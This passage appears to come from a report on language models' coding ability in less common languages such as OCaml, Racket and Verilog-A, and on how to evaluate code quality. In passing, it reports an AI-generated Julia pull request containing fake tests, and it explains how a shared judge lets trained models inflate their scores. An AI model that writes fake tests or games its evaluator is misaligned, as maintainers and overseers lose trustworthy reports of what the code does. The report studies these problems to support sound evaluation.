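| GDScript (games) | 50.0% | 66.7% | 47.1% |
| Verilog | 68.0% | 65.4% | 42.4% |
| Structured Text | 38.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Verilog-A (analogue circuits) | 19.4% | 8.3% | 5.1% |
| Behavior Tree XML (robots) | 1.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| OpenQASM 3 (quantum circuits) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues give several explanations for the failures:

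- **Specialist knowledge.** Languages with more domain terms and special functions had lower scores. The correlation was −0.51, but with only 18 languages it could be anywhere from −0.77 to almost zero.
- **Misleading resemblance.** Verilog-A looks like Verilog, but it describes continuous voltages and currents, which follow different rules.
- **Structure.** Behavior Tree XML has a familiar format and few technical terms. Its meaning depends on how the parts of the tree fit together, and models often produced valid files that described the wrong behaviour.
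- **Older versions.** Models mixed OpenQASM 3 with the syntax of earlier versions, which they had probably seen more often.

The choice of language accounted for 77% of the variation in semantic scores and the choice of model for 8%. The model may still matter substantially, because the tasks and checks also differ between languages, so the 77% partly reflects task difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also left out the leading closed models. GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on the Structured Text benchmark by Chen, Hu and colleagues, more than twice the best score here, although the tasks differ as well as the model.

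### How far the gap to Python has closed

Few published results cover the leading models of late 2026 in OCaml, Racket or Fortran, so any estimate of today's gap relies partly on results from older models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 6% in both OCaml and Fortran without extended reasoning in the Agnostics experiments, but those figures no longer describe the state of the art.

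*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* gives one of the clearest comparisons between languages because it uses the same 227 hard problems in every one. The table shows pass@1 for two older OpenAI models, of which only o3-mini reasons at length before answering.

| Model | Python | Haskell | Julia | Racket | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 54% | 52% | 32% | 1% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 84% | 73% | 52% | 1% |

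o3-mini's gap to Python was only 5 points in Haskell but still 37 in Racket. Neither model could look anything up or run its code, and this limitation matters most for a language as new as MoonBit. Coding agents have since built whole parsers and interpreters in MoonBit from written specifications.

Lang and colleagues used Java as the common language for comparison and found less progress. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the gap to Java grew from 7 to 9 points in OCaml and from 17 to 19 in Haskell. The researchers had switched off GPT-5's reasoning, so the model might have done better in normal use.

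Part of Java's lead may also come from problems in the models' training data. GPT-4o's Java score fell from 52% on problems published before its training cutoff to 33% on later ones, while its OCaml and Haskell scores stayed about the same. The gap on new problems could therefore be much smaller than the average gap.

The leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a Python benchmark, by September 2026 (Kadam, 2026, *Beyond Passing Tests*). Common benchmarks now separate the best models so poorly that unfamiliar languages have become a useful test. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compares six coding agents that score near the ceiling on common benchmarks but differ far more on EsoLang-Bench, which uses deliberately strange languages. The agents adapt by metaprogramming, or writing a program that generates other code.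 Code generated this way can pass every test and still be unreadable.

On short, self-contained functions, the gap has probably become small for languages such as Haskell and Lua. It was still large for Racket in the last published comparison, and DSLs that need specialist knowledge have the lowest scores.

### Two OCaml functions that pass the same tests

Both functions below count how often a number in a list is larger than the one before it. The first uses a loop and a mutable counter:

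```ocaml
let rises (xs : int list) : int =
  let a = Array.of_list xs in
  let count = ref 0 in
  for i = 1 to Array.length a - 1 do
    if a.(i) > a.(i - 1) then count := !count + 1
  done;
  !count
```

The second uses pattern matching:

```ocaml
let rec rises (xs : int list) : int =
  match xs with
  | a :: (b :: _ as rest) ->
      (if b > a then 1 else 0) + rises rest
  | _ -> 0
```

Suppose two OCaml functions both return 0 for `[]` and `[3]`, and 2 for `[1; 4; 2; 5]`, so a test suite gives them the same reward. The first copies the list into an array and indexes into it. Many OCaml programmers would prefer the second, which works on the list directly and has no index to get wrong.

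The second version isn't always the better choice, because each call waits for the next one to finish, so a very long list could exhaust the program's stack. An expert who expected such lists might rewrite it with a running total, or accept the loop in the first version, since code outside the function can't access the counter. A script that searches for `ref` would flag the first version and miss the stack problem in the second.

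Lang and colleagues ran a search of this kind and found mutable references and assignments in 80% of GPT-5's OCaml programs, up from 42% for GPT-4o. The figure for Haskell was 88%, but that search also counted `let` bindings, which are ordinary in Haskell. Their prompt asked only for a correct program that passes the tests.

Asking GPT-5 to revise its OCaml programs in an idiomatic functional style raised the number of correct programs from 376 to 396 out of 721, and the share of correct programs without style warnings from 44% to 87%. The share of all tasks with a program that was both correct and free of warnings therefore roughly doubled, from 23% to 48%. Much of the poor style seems to come from what the prompt asks for, which a developer can change without training the model.

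It is also unclear whether style generally gets worse as models improve. Kadam found that maintainability rose with capability across thirteen current models, though not in tests designed for functional languages.

Even the best models fall short of senior engineers' standards in general software work. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7% for its top models, which include Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tracks how code deteriorates as agents extend it. On that benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 69% of the steps by the core measure but only 16% by the strictest.

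### What maintainers object to

Most expert reviews of AI-written OCaml are public arguments over pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. One contributor had Claude write more than 13,000 lines to let programmers debug native OCaml programs on a Mac. In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, he says he uses OCaml but is not a compiler developer by trade.

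According to BestHub's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, the maintainer Gabriel Scherer closed the request. He raised three objections that a test suite would not have raised: nobody had discussed the design beforehand, reviewing and maintaining so much code would be a heavy burden, and the AI had assigned copyright to real people.

The same contributor sent about 22,000 lines to a Julia project in the pull request *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*. A maintainer closed it as "slop" and complained of unreviewed code with fake tests. Another package author in the thread said he would have refused it too, partly because he could not have maintained the package afterwards.

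Experts also question translated code that stays too close to the design of the original. In *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust*, a forum member says he would have started by asking what an idiomatic Rust design would look like. The same criticism applies to training data made of Python programs translated into OCaml.

These are extreme cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the code. People rarely argue about small, competent patches. An OCaml maintainer says in *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a forum thread started by JF, that he prefers to judge contributions by the quality of the result, as long as contributors are open about their tools. The project's rules forbid "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand" but do not ban AI assistance.

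In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, the creator of Gleam checked 50 benchmark problems that the researchers had translated with ChatGPT's help and corrected by hand. He found no major errors and mostly suggested style changes.

### When the reward and the score come from the same source

A team without OCaml experts will often use the same kind of test or model judge both to train the model and to measure the result. Suppose the judge was trained mostly on Python and scores loops higher than recursion. Training on its choices makes the model write more loops. The same judge, or another with a similar bias, then gives the new code a higher score, while an OCaml programmer might think the code had got worse.

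The Siemens evaluation had this weakness, since one OpenAI model labelled the training pairs and another graded the results. Studies that involve no training can have it too. The best method in *DSL-Bench* raised semantic scores by an average of 16.3 points on five languages, but it let the models repair their programs using feedback from the benchmark's evaluator. Lang and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the style checkers' warnings, then used the same checkers to count the clean programs. The share of clean programs was 91% with the warnings and 87% without them, so in this case most of the gain did not depend on seeing the warnings.

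Kadam's experiments show that a score can mislead when it measures only the quality a technique was meant to improve. One technique feeds warnings from an automatic code analyser back to the model. Kadam compared it with a simple baseline that generates several programs at the same cost and keeps the one ranked best. The feedback technique beat the baseline only on the number of warnings, and a separate model judge rated its code lower than the baseline's for every model tested. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve.

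### A small blind comparison

A few experts who had no part in designing the reward can provide an independent check. To compare a model before and after training, a team could do the following:

1. Collect about 100 realistic tasks and keep them out of the training data.
2. Have both versions write one program for each task, and run the same hidden tests on all of them. Report the pass rates separately, then keep the tasks that both versions solved.
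3. Format all the programs with the same tool, remove any comments that reveal their origin, and shuffle the order within each pair.
4. Ask two experts separately which program they would rather maintain. Let them answer "can't tell", and ask whether either program has a fault that would make them reject it.
5. Have the automatic judge choose between the same programs, and compare its choices with the experts'.

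The question about serious faults prevents good formatting from making up for a dangerous mistake. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, is stricter. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it scores each submission against a weighted rubric but gives zero to any that fails an essential criterion.

If the experts agree on a winner in 60 pairs, the new version needs to win at least 39 of them for a split that uneven to occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A test of this size would detect a true preference of 70% about five times in six, but a preference of 60% only about one time in four. Developers in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* took 7.8 minutes per pair, and at that rate 60 pairs would take each expert about eight hours.

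The last step exposes circularity. If the judge prefers the new version in 48 of the 60 pairs and the experts prefer it in only 30, the experts don't value most of the improvement the judge reports. The team should correct the judge before using it for more training.

Cassano and colleagues' blind grading of Racket programs worked in much the same way, but it covered only short functions, which cannot reveal the design and maintenance problems that the OCaml and Julia reviewers raised. So a team should include some tasks that change an existing project. If it trains on the experts' choices, it will also need new tasks for the next comparison, because the old ones will no longer be independent of the training data.
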